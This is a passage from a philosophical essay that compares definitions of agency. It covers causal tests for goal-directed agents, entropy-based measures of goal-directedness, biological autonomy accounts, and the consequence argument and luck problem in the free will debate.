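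This doesn't yet distinguish what the mouse is after from what merely helps it. For that, the algorithm needs further experiments. An arrow from the mechanism of a variable *W* to the mechanism of a variable *V* is "terminal" if:

- *V*'s mechanism still responds to *W*'s when the experimenter stops *W* from affecting anything else;
- *V*'s mechanism no longer responds to *W*'s when the experimenter stops *V* from affecting anything.

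The arrow from *q* to the mouse's rule is terminal for two reasons. First, the mouse still responds to *q* when the effects of *U* are stopped, because *U* has no further effects in the model. Second, if the experimenter arranged for the mouse to land on the right with probability one half, whatever it chose, its choice would make no difference to its chance of cheese, and it would have no reason to adjust its rule to *q*.

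For the arrow from *p*, the experimenter has to stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, perhaps by feeding it in half the rounds wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to take account of the ice. It stops responding to *p*, so this arrow isn't terminal. In the finished graph, the double line is the terminal arrow:

```
  +================================+
  v                                |
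 rule <------------ p              q
  |                 |              |
  v                 v              v
  D  ------------>  X  --------->  U
```

A second algorithm uses the terminal arrows to assign roles. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism. It is a utility, something that matters to the agent for its own sake, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In this example, *D* is a decision, *U* is a utility, and *X* is neither. If no mechanism responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents.

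Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms give the correct result under five assumptions. Agents must always choose the best available policy and never switch between equally good ones for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable respond to its causes in any way. Only decisions may have mechanisms with terminal arrows entering them. The theorem therefore assumes that only an agent's decisions adapt to changed consequences. It shows that experiments would find the agents if that is true, but it can't show that such adaptation is agency.

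The remaining assumption is that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate group. This is false when a person and a robot share a goal, and the procedure then merges them into one agent. The procedure can also miss an agent whose choices affect its own interests only through another agent's response.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the temperature falls below 20 degrees, and the room will keep getting colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt to the change, it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

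They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so the training process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't an agent, because it no longer changes after training.

Counting a thermostat and its designers together as an agent may seem like a trick, because the designers are already agents and adding the thermostat doesn't make them more adaptable. By the same reasoning, a spoon and its maker would together be an agent.

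The verdict is more useful for showing where the adapting happens. If a plumber had cut the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together would pass the test, because the plumber would have cut the rock differently for a wider pipe. The rock itself would be no different from one that had rolled there. This explains why we say a thermostat is *for* keeping a room warm, without requiring a purpose inside it. It also supports the critic who said that when a machine looks up its moves in a list, the agent is whoever wrote the list, since the author would have written a different list for different consequences, while the list itself stays the same when the consequences change.

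Animals are harder to classify. If an ant's inherited reflex begins to harm it, the ant may keep reacting the same way until it dies, while natural selection changes the reflex over many generations. For that reflex, the adapting system is the lineage, and the ant, like the thermostat, doesn't adapt. Most people would still say that the ant acts and the thermostat doesn't. By this definition, they are right only to the extent that an ant can learn within its own lifetime.

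An engineer could also easily build a thermostat that passes the test, by adding a chip that checks whether the room has warmed after an hour of heating and reverses the switch if it hasn't. The device would then adapt to the altered heater without its designers' help. But the chip's rule never changes, so we could equally well say that the device has a fixed policy with one more input.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* with the example of a mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes towards it. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent if the model includes separate mechanism variables, but finds none if the model represents the cheese's position only as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, although the situation is essentially the same. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition does not specify what makes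 a variable a mechanism. Thinking in terms of repeated rounds helps, since a mechanism is then whatever stays in force from round to round, but someone still has to decide what counts as a round.

### A measure with degrees

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Like Orseau and colleagues, they build on Dennett's intentional stance, but they measure how much better the system's choices can be predicted from a goal than by random guessing.

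To get predictions from a goal, they need to know how a system that pursues it more or less competently would behave. For each level of average success, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a single choice, these policies have the form

*π*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* × *E*[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(*β* × *E*[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

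Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is an option, *E*[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the average utility that option would bring, and the sum runs over all options *d*′. The number *β* measures competence. At zero, the choice is random, and as *β* grows, the best option becomes more and more likely. If there are *n* options, the score of the system's actual policy *π* is

MEG = max over *β* of *E*[ log *π*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ]

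where the average is over the situations the system meets and the choices it makes in them. For a series of choices, the scores add up, and the predictions also take account of later rewards.

Suppose the mouse that can see the cheese goes towards it 80 per cent of the time, and that *U* is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction is that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which corresponds to *β* = log 2. In natural logarithms, the average log-probability of its choices is then

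0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing at random gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always went away from it would score the same, because such reliable avoidance isn't due to chance either. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal that it can't affect.

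MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows the traveller towards it. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. When they extended the goal to three squares, the best policy scored only 16.8, because many more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. Policies that moved at random a tenth of the time scored 2.4, and those that did so half the time scored 0.2.

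The score depends on which situations the system meets. A mouse that always turns right, whatever it sees, scores zero if the cheese is on each side equally often, 0.37 if the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, and the full 0.69 if it is always on the right. Similarly, if we treat the rock's size as its choice, and exactly one size is best for blocking the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score for as long as nobody changes the pipe.

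MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may not hold in new circumstances. They suggest that applying it under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do with their test, might separate a system's real goals from goals that only happen to fit its behavior. Combining the two would give a measure that has degrees and excludes the rock, but they left this to future work.

Other difficulties would remain. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese, where nobody could tell whether it was searching for cheese or just wandering. MEG is zero for every mouse in this maze, no matter how hungry it is. They describe a proposal by Everitt and colleagues that partly addresses this, which is to establish what a system is capable of, calculate the best it could do with those capabilities, and compare that with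 what it does.

They also ask exactly what the mouse's goal is. It might want this piece of cheese or any piece, and to eat it now or keep it for later. An experimenter can answer such questions one by one, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, but some finer distinction always remains untested.

### Agents made of parts

An actor-critic is a learning program with two parts. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues consider what happens if an experimenter changes the effects of actions. The critic revises its predictions, and the actor changes its choices only because the critic has changed. If the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor doesn't respond. The procedure therefore identifies two agents, an actor that aims at a high prediction and a critic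 that aims at an accurate one.

Neither part aims at the reward, but the program as a whole seems to. If we leave the critic out of the model, the graph shows a single agent choosing actions for the sake of reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both this graph and the more detailed one as accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supply the missing argument for accepting both in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. A simpler model is a valid summary of a detailed one if it gives the right results both without intervention and under every intervention the two models share. They prove that the single-agent graph meets this condition.

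They also tighten the definition because, as with Biehl and Virgo's, a goal that every outcome satisfies equally would make anything count as an agent, even the rock. They call an agent non-trivial only if its way of choosing differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

A further theorem limits how agents can arise from parts. If none of the parts' mechanisms responds to any other mechanism, the whole is not a non-trivial agent, provided that the simpler model keeps every distinction among the things the whole responds to. The proviso is needed because leaving out such a distinction can make a fixed rule appear to change. For example, if we describe a thermostat without mentioning temperature, it seems to change its policy with the season, because it is on most of the time in January and hardly ever in July.

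Jørgensen and colleagues used simulations to test how far a country behaves like a single agent. A thousand citizens of five countries voted on how much their own country should pollute, and the experimenters altered some citizens' preferences. A model that treated each country as a single agent then predicted the results. When the countries used the median vote, the model's error was 89 per cent lower than that of a baseline that predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9 per cent higher than the baseline's. How closely a country resembles a single agent can therefore depend on its voting rule, even when its citizens are the same.

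### What counts as observing

Applying these definitions requires more than passive observation. Kenton and colleagues assume that they have experimental data, and MacDermott and colleagues need to be able to run different policies in the system's environment. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to test the agent in environments the observer designs, and the agent must pursue its goal perfectly in all of them.

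*Artificial Empathy* (2026) proposes a way to detect agents by observation alone. An AI system would look for parts of its surroundings that it can predict using variations of its own dynamics, much as people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. This might be a good way to find likely agents, but the system could miss agents unlike itself or mistake a recording of a similar agent for an agent.

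A definition of agency as adaptation must therefore include events that would happen under intervention. This requirement adds nothing non-physical. In the Game of Life, anyone who knows the rule can change a few cells, run the grid again and compare the results. Elsewhere, an observer needs experiments or a causal model she has good reason to trust. We can't repeat the invention of the thermostat with a different heater, so the claim that its designers would have adapted rests on what we already know about engineers.

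Interventions can also reveal what a system has learned about its environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that a system able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. They recover the model from the way the system's policy responds to interventions. In a related result, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system must have learned to predict its environment if it can achieve many different goals with a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible performance. This holds however the system was built or trained. The thermostat with the extra chip adapts to only one change, so it only has to store whether the heater heats or cools.

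## Agency as a kind of internal organisation

A bacterium starves if it keeps failing to find sugar, but a thermostat is not harmed if the room stays cold, even if it has an extra chip that lets it adapt to a heater that cools the room. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) bases its definition on this kind of difference. It holds that an agent continually maintains itself as a distinct system, and that its actions help it to do so. On this definition, a machine that behaved exactly like a bacterium would be an agent only if it also had the right internal organisation.

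Barandiaran and colleagues object that many earlier definitions use terms they should explain. A standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for example, defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, but does not define perceiving or acting. Barandiaran and colleagues start from an ordinary description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They turn this description into three conditions, called individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

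### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration around it is rising, so on average it moves towards the sugar.

Individuality means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. The reactions inside a bacterium produce its membrane, and the membrane keeps in the molecules that the reactions need. By contrast, a desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only for someone who works there. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agents can't all get their boundaries from observers, because an observer is an agent too and would need another observer to mark her off, and so on forever. But this shows at most that some things are individuals without an observer marking them off. A stone might be one of them, so the claim that only self-producing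 things qualify needs separate support.

The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system is the source of its activity. The bacterium and the water push on each other, so it isn't obvious why the bacterium is the one that acts. The agent isn't always the side that supplies the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements of its wings. Checking whether changes in one side regularly come before changes in the other may not identify the agent either, because someone diving off a cliff moves in almost the same way as someone falling off it, and after the first split second gravity and air resistance dominate both movements.

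Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker condition, that the agent sometimes changes the terms of the interaction:

d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), for a limited time

Here *S* is the state of the agent, *E* is the state of its environment, *Q* is all the conditions that shape their interaction, and *p* is those conditions that the agent changes. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike, and only the third treats them differently. The diver's muscles change *p* by taking her from solid rock into free fall. A bacterium changes *p* when it reverses its flagella and turns a run into a tumble. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits but doesn't meet the condition, because the mother controls the warming. A thermostat seems to meet it, since its switch determines whether the heater warms the room.

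Normativity is meant to exclude movements such as the tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease. The tremors come from her own body, but we don't regard them as her actions, and Barandiaran and colleagues say this is because no norm of hers applies to them. A norm is something that a system can fail to meet. The law of gravity isn't a norm for a planet, because the planet can't fail to follow it. A bacterium, however, can fail to reach sugar, and without food its chemical reactions will stop. The norm must also come from the system itself. A thermostat that leaves a room at 15 degrees fails by our standards, but nothing in the thermostat depends on the room being warm.

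### A network that keeps itself going

These conditions still mention norms and being the source of activity, so Barandiaran and colleagues look for a type of organisation that would produce all three. On their full definition, a system is an agent if:

- it is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down if isolated from the network;
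- it depends on conditions that in turn depend on its environment;
- it alters its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of its processes.

The definition isn't circular, because it doesn't mention acting or wanting. A biologist could apply it by interrupting one process and seeing which others stop. Sunlight keeps a plant alive but doesn't depend on the plant, so it is part of the plant's environment. A candle flame comes closer to meeting the definition, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it, but it has no process that protects it from a draught.

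The network criterion doesn't always give the expected boundary. If some clover depends on bees for pollination and the bees depend on the clover for nectar, together they form a network whose parts would run down in isolation. Barandiaran and colleagues could accept this, because they allow autonomous systems of different sizes to overlap. But then both the bee and the larger system of bees and clover meet the criterion, so it doesn't determine which of them is the agent.

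The definition also fits ordinary ideas of action poorly. A woman who shivers in the cold alters her exchange of heat with her surroundings, which helps to keep her alive, so her shivering seems to count as agency, although most people would say that it happens to her. When she lights a cigarette she does something, but it doesn't help to maintain her body. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that people also have norms that don't derive from biology, and that a habit such as smoking may itself be a self-sustaining process. That would let lighting the cigarette count. To exclude the shivering, they would have to appeal to a requirement that they put in a footnote and admit is hard to spell out, that the regulation must involve the system as a whole. A subsystem that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system counts as an external constraint on the agent. This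 is presumably why the bacterium among their examples is one whose metabolism influences its swimming.

### Survival as the source of norms

The philosopher of biology Alvaro Moreno has long defended a similar view, with a stronger emphasis on metabolism. *Biological Autonomy*, his 2015 book with Matteo Mossio, calls the organisation of a living thing a closure of constraints. A constraint is a part that channels a process, as a membrane channels the flow of molecules. Closure means that the constraints produce and maintain one another. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* explains that, on this account, agency belongs to the constraints that regulate the organism's dealings with its environment. A bacterium's flagellum is one of these, because it moves the cell towards food that the cell needs to rebuild itself, including the flagellum. The goal is to maintain the whole organisation,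 and the norm is whatever the organisation needs to exist. Viruses do not count as agents on this account, because they affect their surroundings in this way only as part of a cell's organisation.

Moreno and Arantza Etxeberria argue in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2005) that in the simplest organisms, building oneself and acting on the world are two aspects of one organisation and involve the same material processes. The two are easier to tell apart in larger animals that depend on moving about, because these animals have a specialised system for sensing and movement that is decoupled from metabolism.

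Fulda has two objections to deriving goals from survival. One is that an animal can fail to reach a goal and still survive, as when it tries to catch an insect and misses. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (2013) addresses this with a model of a minimal metabolism that climbs a chemical gradient. The model treats viability as a matter of degree and allows for reversible failures, so an animal that misses a meal can move closer to death and then recover. This seems a good answer for food, but it is less help with a Pacific salmon, which swims upstream, spawns and dies. Spawning is as clear a goal as any in biology, but it doesn't maintain the salmon.

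The other objection is that causing one's own survival is not the same as pursuing a goal. A cheetah that turns left to catch a gazelle would have turned right if the gazelle had gone right. The goal explains the turn because the cheetah would have done whatever the goal required, within its abilities. We can't work out what this cheetah would have done if the gazelle had gone right from the fact that hunting keeps cheetahs alive. Fulda's condition resembles Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a policy changes with its consequences, and neither refers to self-maintenance.

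Fulda prefers to define agency by how organisms respond to opportunities and obstacles, an approach he takes from Denis Walsh, and to use Moreno's account to explain what makes such responses possible. He compares agency to viscosity. Honey, water and milk all resist flowing, though their molecules differ, and physicists can study this resistance without first specifying what the liquids are made of. If the comparison holds, closure of constraints explains how living things manage to be agents, without defining agency. Fulda acknowledges the drawback that Walsh defines goals, opportunities and the organism's repertoire in terms of one another. Walsh's definition therefore doesn't specify which physical systems have them.

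### Does an agent have to be alive?

Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is enough for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions with its surroundings, but that it isn't necessary. They require the network's processes to be precarious, meaning that the processes would die out if the network didn't keep them going. These processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Someone's habit of a morning walk, for example, lasts partly because each walk makes the next one more likely, and it fades if she stops.

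Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, traces the distinction to Maturana and Varela, who called the self-production of living things autopoiesis. Varela later proposed autonomy as a more general property that non-living systems could share. Tomczyk argues that a group of people, or a person together with a device, can meet all three conditions without being a living thing, but only because some of its parts are alive. The obvious difficulty for a wholly artificial system is individuality, because a designer has decided where it begins and ends. She thinks that an autonomous artificial system, if someone ever created one, would function just like an organism without being biologically alive.

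So the theory requires a body only in a weak sense. Some physical process must keep the network going, but it need not be metabolism, and the matter involved can be replaced.

It is less clear whether the network could exist in a simulation. In a simulated cell, the membrane would break down if the simulated reactions stopped, so each process depends on the others as the definition demands. But the computer could store a dead cell as easily as a living one, and its electricity would keep flowing either way. Moreno requires a system to channel real energy and matter into its own upkeep, so he would presumably not count a simulated cell as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues define dependence so broadly that they have less reason to exclude simulated cells.

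### Rules that change with the system's activity

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, drop the requirement of self-maintenance. They want a test that applies equally to software, electronic components and cultures of living neurons. They propose that a system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rule by which it responds to inputs. They don't claim that this condition is sufficient.

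They sort systems into three classes. If *I* is the input, *R* the output and *ε* a random error, the classes are:

Class I: *R*(*t*) = *α*(*t*) × *I*(*t*) + *ε*(*t*)

Class II: *R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + *ε*(*t*)

Class III: *R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ, with *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

A Class I system multiplies its input by a factor *α*, which may vary over time but doesn't depend on the input. It has no memory, and apart from the error, one can work out the input from the output. In Class II, the transformation *T* can change the input so much that nobody could recover it, and the system may remember earlier inputs, but *T* itself stays the same. In Class III, *T* changes after each output according to a further rule, *G*.

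Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class. The Class II device was a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before. The Class III device was a memristor with two extra variables that slowly adjust the strength and offset of its input in response to its own recent activity.

| Simulated device | Response to an input that jumps between two values | Output plotted against a smoothly varying input | Delay between input and output |
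|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostatic switch (Class I) | follows at once | two fixed lines | none |
| Memristor (Class II) | follows gradually | a loop that repeats exactly | small and constant |
| Adaptive memristor (Class III) | follows gradually, and drifts from cycle to cycle | a loop that keeps shifting | grows steadily |

They also fed the devices a wave that sped up from one cycle every ten seconds to ten cycles a second, and measured how strongly each device responded in successive four-second windows. The thermostatic switch's response stayed constant and the memristor's settled to a constant level. The adaptive memristor's response rose clearly after about thirty seconds.

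Kagan and colleagues classify thermostats inconsistently. They list "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats under Class II, but a bang-bang controller is one that switches fully on or fully off. By their own definitions, even the simplest on/off thermostat belongs in Class II. One can't recover the input from the output, because the heating is on whether the room is at 12 degrees or 17. They also include applying a threshold among the things *T* can do. They may have been thinking of thermostats with a margin, which have a memory, but they don't say so.

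The simulation doesn't resolve this, because the simulated switch turns on and off at regular intervals whatever the input, like a heating timer rather than a thermostat. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's main purpose, since neither Class I nor Class II is enough for agency.

The line between Class II and Class III matters more. Kagan and colleagues put the ordinary memristor in Class II because the law that governs it is fixed, even though its internal state changes. But a fixed law also governs the adaptive memristor. Its offset, *b*, changes according to

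d*b*/d*t* = *γ* × (*η*\* − *η̄*)

where *η̄* is a running average of the device's internal state, *η*\* is a fixed target and *γ* is a fixed rate. The offset rises when the average is below the target and falls when it is above, much as a thermostat turns the heating up in a cold room and down in a warm one. If we count *b* as part of the device's state instead of part of its rule, the device moves into Class II. The same is possible for any Class III system, because *T* and *G* together make up one fixed rule with a larger memory. Ohmura and colleagues' index sequences lost their independence in the same way, once the description of the system included the memory that stored them.

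A kitchen knife also meets the condition. It cuts a tomato if the pressure exceeds a certain level, and each cut blunts the edge and raises that level, so its output changes its later response. The condition is only meant to be necessary, so the knife doesn't refute it, but the example shows how little it excludes. The condition may also exclude too much. Kagan and colleagues say that a thermostat lacks the internal dynamics to evaluate alternative possibilities. A chess program that searches through thousands of moves has such dynamics, but if it never learns, it always turns positions into moves in the same way and therefore belongs in Class II. The adaptive memristor is in Class III even though it doesn't evaluate anything.

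### Modelling the surroundings

*A minimalist account of agency in physics*, by Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, comes closer to treating agency as the ability to represent alternatives. It defines an agent as a system that processes information and models its surroundings, with the modelling "geared towards successive interaction". To model its surroundings, a system need only sort the data it receives into categories and have the result affect what it does later. Storing information isn't enough. More complex agents have feedback among their models. At the next level, agents select responses using stored patterns, and at the highest level they simulate situations they have never met.

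The definition doesn't require an agent to be made of any particular material, and Barzegar and colleagues consider how simple an agent could be. They first say that an elementary particle can't be an agent, because something with no parts can't organise information, but that a system of four electrons might be one. They then say that even a single electron, which has both a position and a spin, could sort its interactions according to these two properties. If it did, and if the result informed its later interactions, it would be an agent. They admit that this is counterintuitive.

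It is hard to see what the second "if" rules out. A magnetic field can turn an electron's spin, and the spin then affects how the electron behaves in the next field it enters. If that counts as using a model, a stone also uses one, because its warmth reflects whether the sun was shining and will melt the frost that settles on it at night. A thermostat easily qualifies, since it sorts rooms into two groups by temperature and switches the heating accordingly.

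Barzegar and colleagues reply that agency has levels, so anyone who wants a stronger notion can add requirements to the minimal one. They want to avoid the view, which they attribute to the physicist Carlo Rovelli, that every interacting system is an agent. Their definition is narrower in principle, but it may not be much narrower in practice without an account of what using a model involves. It would help to follow one of their suggestions and first select the autonomous systems, as Barandiaran and colleagues define them, then ask which of these model their surroundings. The electron and the stone would not qualify, because neither is a network of processes that maintains itself. A bacterium would, and we could say that it uses its information about sugar in the sense that the information helps to keep it alive.

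### Looking inside

The general argument against defining agency by behaviour is that very different mechanisms can behave in the same way. Suppose a lamp on a box is lit whenever someone has pressed a button an even number of times. The box might contain a switch that flips at each press, or a counter that stores the total and checks whether it is even. As long as the counter has room for the total, nobody can tell which it is by pressing the button and watching the lamp. The same is true of more complicated behaviour. For example, a lookup table could make exactly the same moves as a planner. So if agency depends on the mechanism, we can't define it by behaviour.

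The argument needs a reason to think that agency depends on the mechanism. Kagan and colleagues point out that the best poker player may lose because of bad cards, so a system can have an ability that its behaviour doesn't show. But the player's ability would show over a few hundred more hands, so the example is no objection to judging a system by everything it would do in all circumstances, rather than by a single performance. Kagan and colleagues also rely on the intuition that a thermostat isn't an agent, but a behavioural definition could also exclude thermostats, because they behave very differently from animals. In Dennett's view, a system lacks nothing that a believer needs if its behaviour fits beliefs and goals in enough different circumstances.

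Barandiaran and colleagues make the more modest point that attributing norms or individuality on the basis of behaviour alone is less secure than studying the underlying mechanism. This is right as a claim about evidence, because many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour under a limited set of tests and may produce different behaviour in the next one. As a claim about what agency is, it depends on accepting that a self-maintaining organisation matters for its own sake, and the examples of the salmon and the cigarette give some reason to doubt that agency consists only in such organisation.

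Even if agency requires a certain internal organisation, a definition based on observable events would fail only if it were restricted to outward behaviour. Observers can also open a system and record events inside it, such as the flip of a switch. A biochemist can block the production of a bacterium's membrane and see whether its other reactions stop, or disable its flagella and see whether it fares worse where sugar is scarce.

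Oddly, Kagan and colleagues calculated the loops, delays and changes in sensitivity in their simulated devices entirely from inputs and outputs, without examining the devices' internal workings. These tests can show that a response is drifting, but they can't distinguish a system that rewrites its rule from one with a fixed rule and a long memory.

Examining a bacterium's internal processes might still seem to miss the norms. A biochemist can see that sugar keeps the reactions going, but not that the bacterium ought to find sugar. If "good for the bacterium" means only that something helps maintain the network, her experiments have already shown that sugar is good for it. If it means more, Barandiaran and colleagues' definition doesn't include that further meaning, since it mentions only which processes depend on which.

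## Whether action needs an undetermined future

A biochemist who blocks the production of a bacterium's membrane doesn't need to know whether the laws of physics involve chance to see which reactions stop. The tests for goals and for adaptation don't require knowing this either, and we could in principle use them to find agents in a universe as deterministic as the Game of Life. Some philosophers would take this as evidence that the tests are wrong, because they believe nothing in such a universe could act.

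### The consequence argument

The best-known argument for an open future concerns free will, in the sense of being able to act otherwise. Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, imagines a judge who can spare a condemned man by raising his hand at time *T*. The judge thinks it over calmly, under no pressure from anyone, and keeps his hand down.

Let *P*₀ be a full description of the world at some instant before the judge was born, let *P* be a full description of it at *T*, and let *L* be all the laws of physics. Someone can "render a proposition false" if he can do something that would be sufficient for its being false. For example, if a man could have reached Chicago by midnight, he could have rendered false the proposition that he didn't. The argument runs:

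1. If determinism is true, *P*₀ and *L* together entail *P*.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at *T*, *P* would have been false.
3. If step 2 is true, then if the judge could have raised his hand, he could have rendered *P* false.
4. If he could have rendered *P* false, and *P*₀ and *L* together entail *P*, then he could have rendered the combination of *P*₀ and *L* false.
5. If he could have rendered that combination false, he could have rendered *L* false.
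6. He could not have rendered *L* false.
7. Therefore, if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

The first three steps follow from what the terms mean. Step 4 holds because anything that makes a conclusion false also makes at least one of its premises false. Step 5 relies on the fact that *P*₀ is about a time before the judge existed. Van Inwagen illustrates this step with the statement that the Spanish Armada was defeated in 1588 and that he never visits Alaska, which he can make false only by going to Alaska.

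To support step 6, he supposes that nothing ever travels faster than light, but that a physicist could build an accelerator that would send protons at twice that speed. She never builds it because it would cost too much. It would then be true, but not a law, that nothing travels faster than light, since nobody can do anything that would falsify a law.

Compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can coexist, usually deny that the past or the laws are fixed in the way the argument requires. *No Easy Compatibilism* reports that many philosophers find this denial too hard to accept. David Lewis's version is easier to accept. If the judge had raised his hand in a deterministic world, the past or the laws would have had to be slightly different. But raising his hand would not itself have broken a law, whereas running the accelerator would. So the judge may have been able to raise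 his hand without having the power to break a law, even if the laws would have had to be different for him to raise it.

Jennan Ismael also denies that laws force anything to happen, and regards them as regularities to which our own actions contribute (summarised in Evans, 2024, *Architects of Our Own Experience*).

These replies weaken the support for step 6, but they don't prove that the judge could have raised his hand. An opponent can insist that an ability is worthless if the actual past and laws of nature rule out using it. Van Inwagen admits that he has no analysis of "can", and much of the dispute is about what that word means.

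### Being able to do otherwise and acting at all

Even if every step is sound, the argument shows only that the judge had no alternative, not that he did nothing. He still deliberated and kept his hand down. The lack of an alternative may affect whether he is to blame for the man's death, although Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that responsibility doesn't require alternatives. Martin Luther, for example, was not disclaiming responsibility when he said that he could do no other.

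A cat acts, but nobody holds it morally responsible, so acting requires less than being responsible. On Davidson's theory, a movement is an action if the agent's desires and beliefs cause it in the right way, which could happen in a deterministic universe. Anyone who thinks that action requires an open future therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on responsibility.

In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that determinism is incompatible with agency of any kind, including the agency of animals. She rejects souls and bases her view on how living things are organised. According to Clarke in *Agency and Incompatibilism*, her examples of agency include dancing, absent-mindedly scratching one's head, and the activities of cows and spiders.

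Her central idea is that an agent settles matters by acting. List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, illustrates this with his choice of coffee over tea one morning. Until he chose, it was open which he would drink, and his choice settled it. According to Philosophy Now, bodily movement can settle something without a decision. The argument is that acting settles something, that one can settle only what is still open, and that nothing is ever open in a deterministic universe.

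The weak point in Steward's argument is the word "settle". In one sense, a goalkeeper settles whether a shot goes in if it would have gone in without her. She can do that in a deterministic universe, because the ball's path depends on where she puts her hands. Steward needs a stronger sense, in which nothing beforehand fixed that she would make the save. Karin Boxer argues that a compatibilist can understand agency without this stronger requirement. List thinks this waters agency down, and he cites surveys in which many people see a tension between determinism and making choices, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. Clarke (2014) also finds Steward's main argument inadequate.

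One reason to side with Boxer is that we would still need to distinguish doing from happening if determinism turned out to be true. A cat that jumps off a shelf would still differ from a cat that slips off it, and a vet who asked which had happened would not be satisfied with the answer that neither cat did anything. Steward could say that the jump is just a special kind of happening, but she would still be drawing the same distinction, without the ordinary word for it.

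She goes further and concludes that determinism is false, according to *AJP Book Note*, a short review of her book. If she is right, we can learn that determinism is false by watching a spider stalk a fly, even though no physics experiment has established it.

### The problem of luck

An undetermined future may not make an action any more the agent's own. If the future is undetermined, two universes could have the same laws and the same history up to nine o'clock, when a woman in a restaurant is wondering whether to call the waiter, and then her arm could go up in one and stay on the table in the other. Her wishes, character and earlier thoughts are the same in both, so nothing about her explains the difference. It looks like luck, and an arm movement that happens by luck is no more her doing than one that was determined by the state of the world in 1900.

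Van Inwagen accepts that this is a serious problem for his own side. He calls it the *Mind* argument, after the journal that often published it. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes his summary of it, that an act that occurs by chance "cannot be under the control of its alleged agent". If free will conflicts with both determinism and indeterminism, nobody could have it. Van Inwagen thinks that people plainly are morally responsible, so he concludes that at least one of the arguments for this result contains a mistake.

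Libertarian philosophers believe that we have free will and that it requires indeterminism. The most widely discussed libertarian reply is Robert Kane's. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2025), Kane wanted to avoid what he called "mysterious" forms of agency, such as uncaused actions or selves outside the laws of nature. He concentrates on cases in which someone's reasons to do what is right conflict with her reasons to do what suits her. She tries to act on each set of reasons, and it is undetermined which effort will succeed. Whichever does, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

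Kane supports this with the example of a man who strikes a glass table top in anger. Suppose it is undetermined whether the glass will break. If it breaks, the man can't excuse himself by saying it broke by chance, because he was trying to break it.

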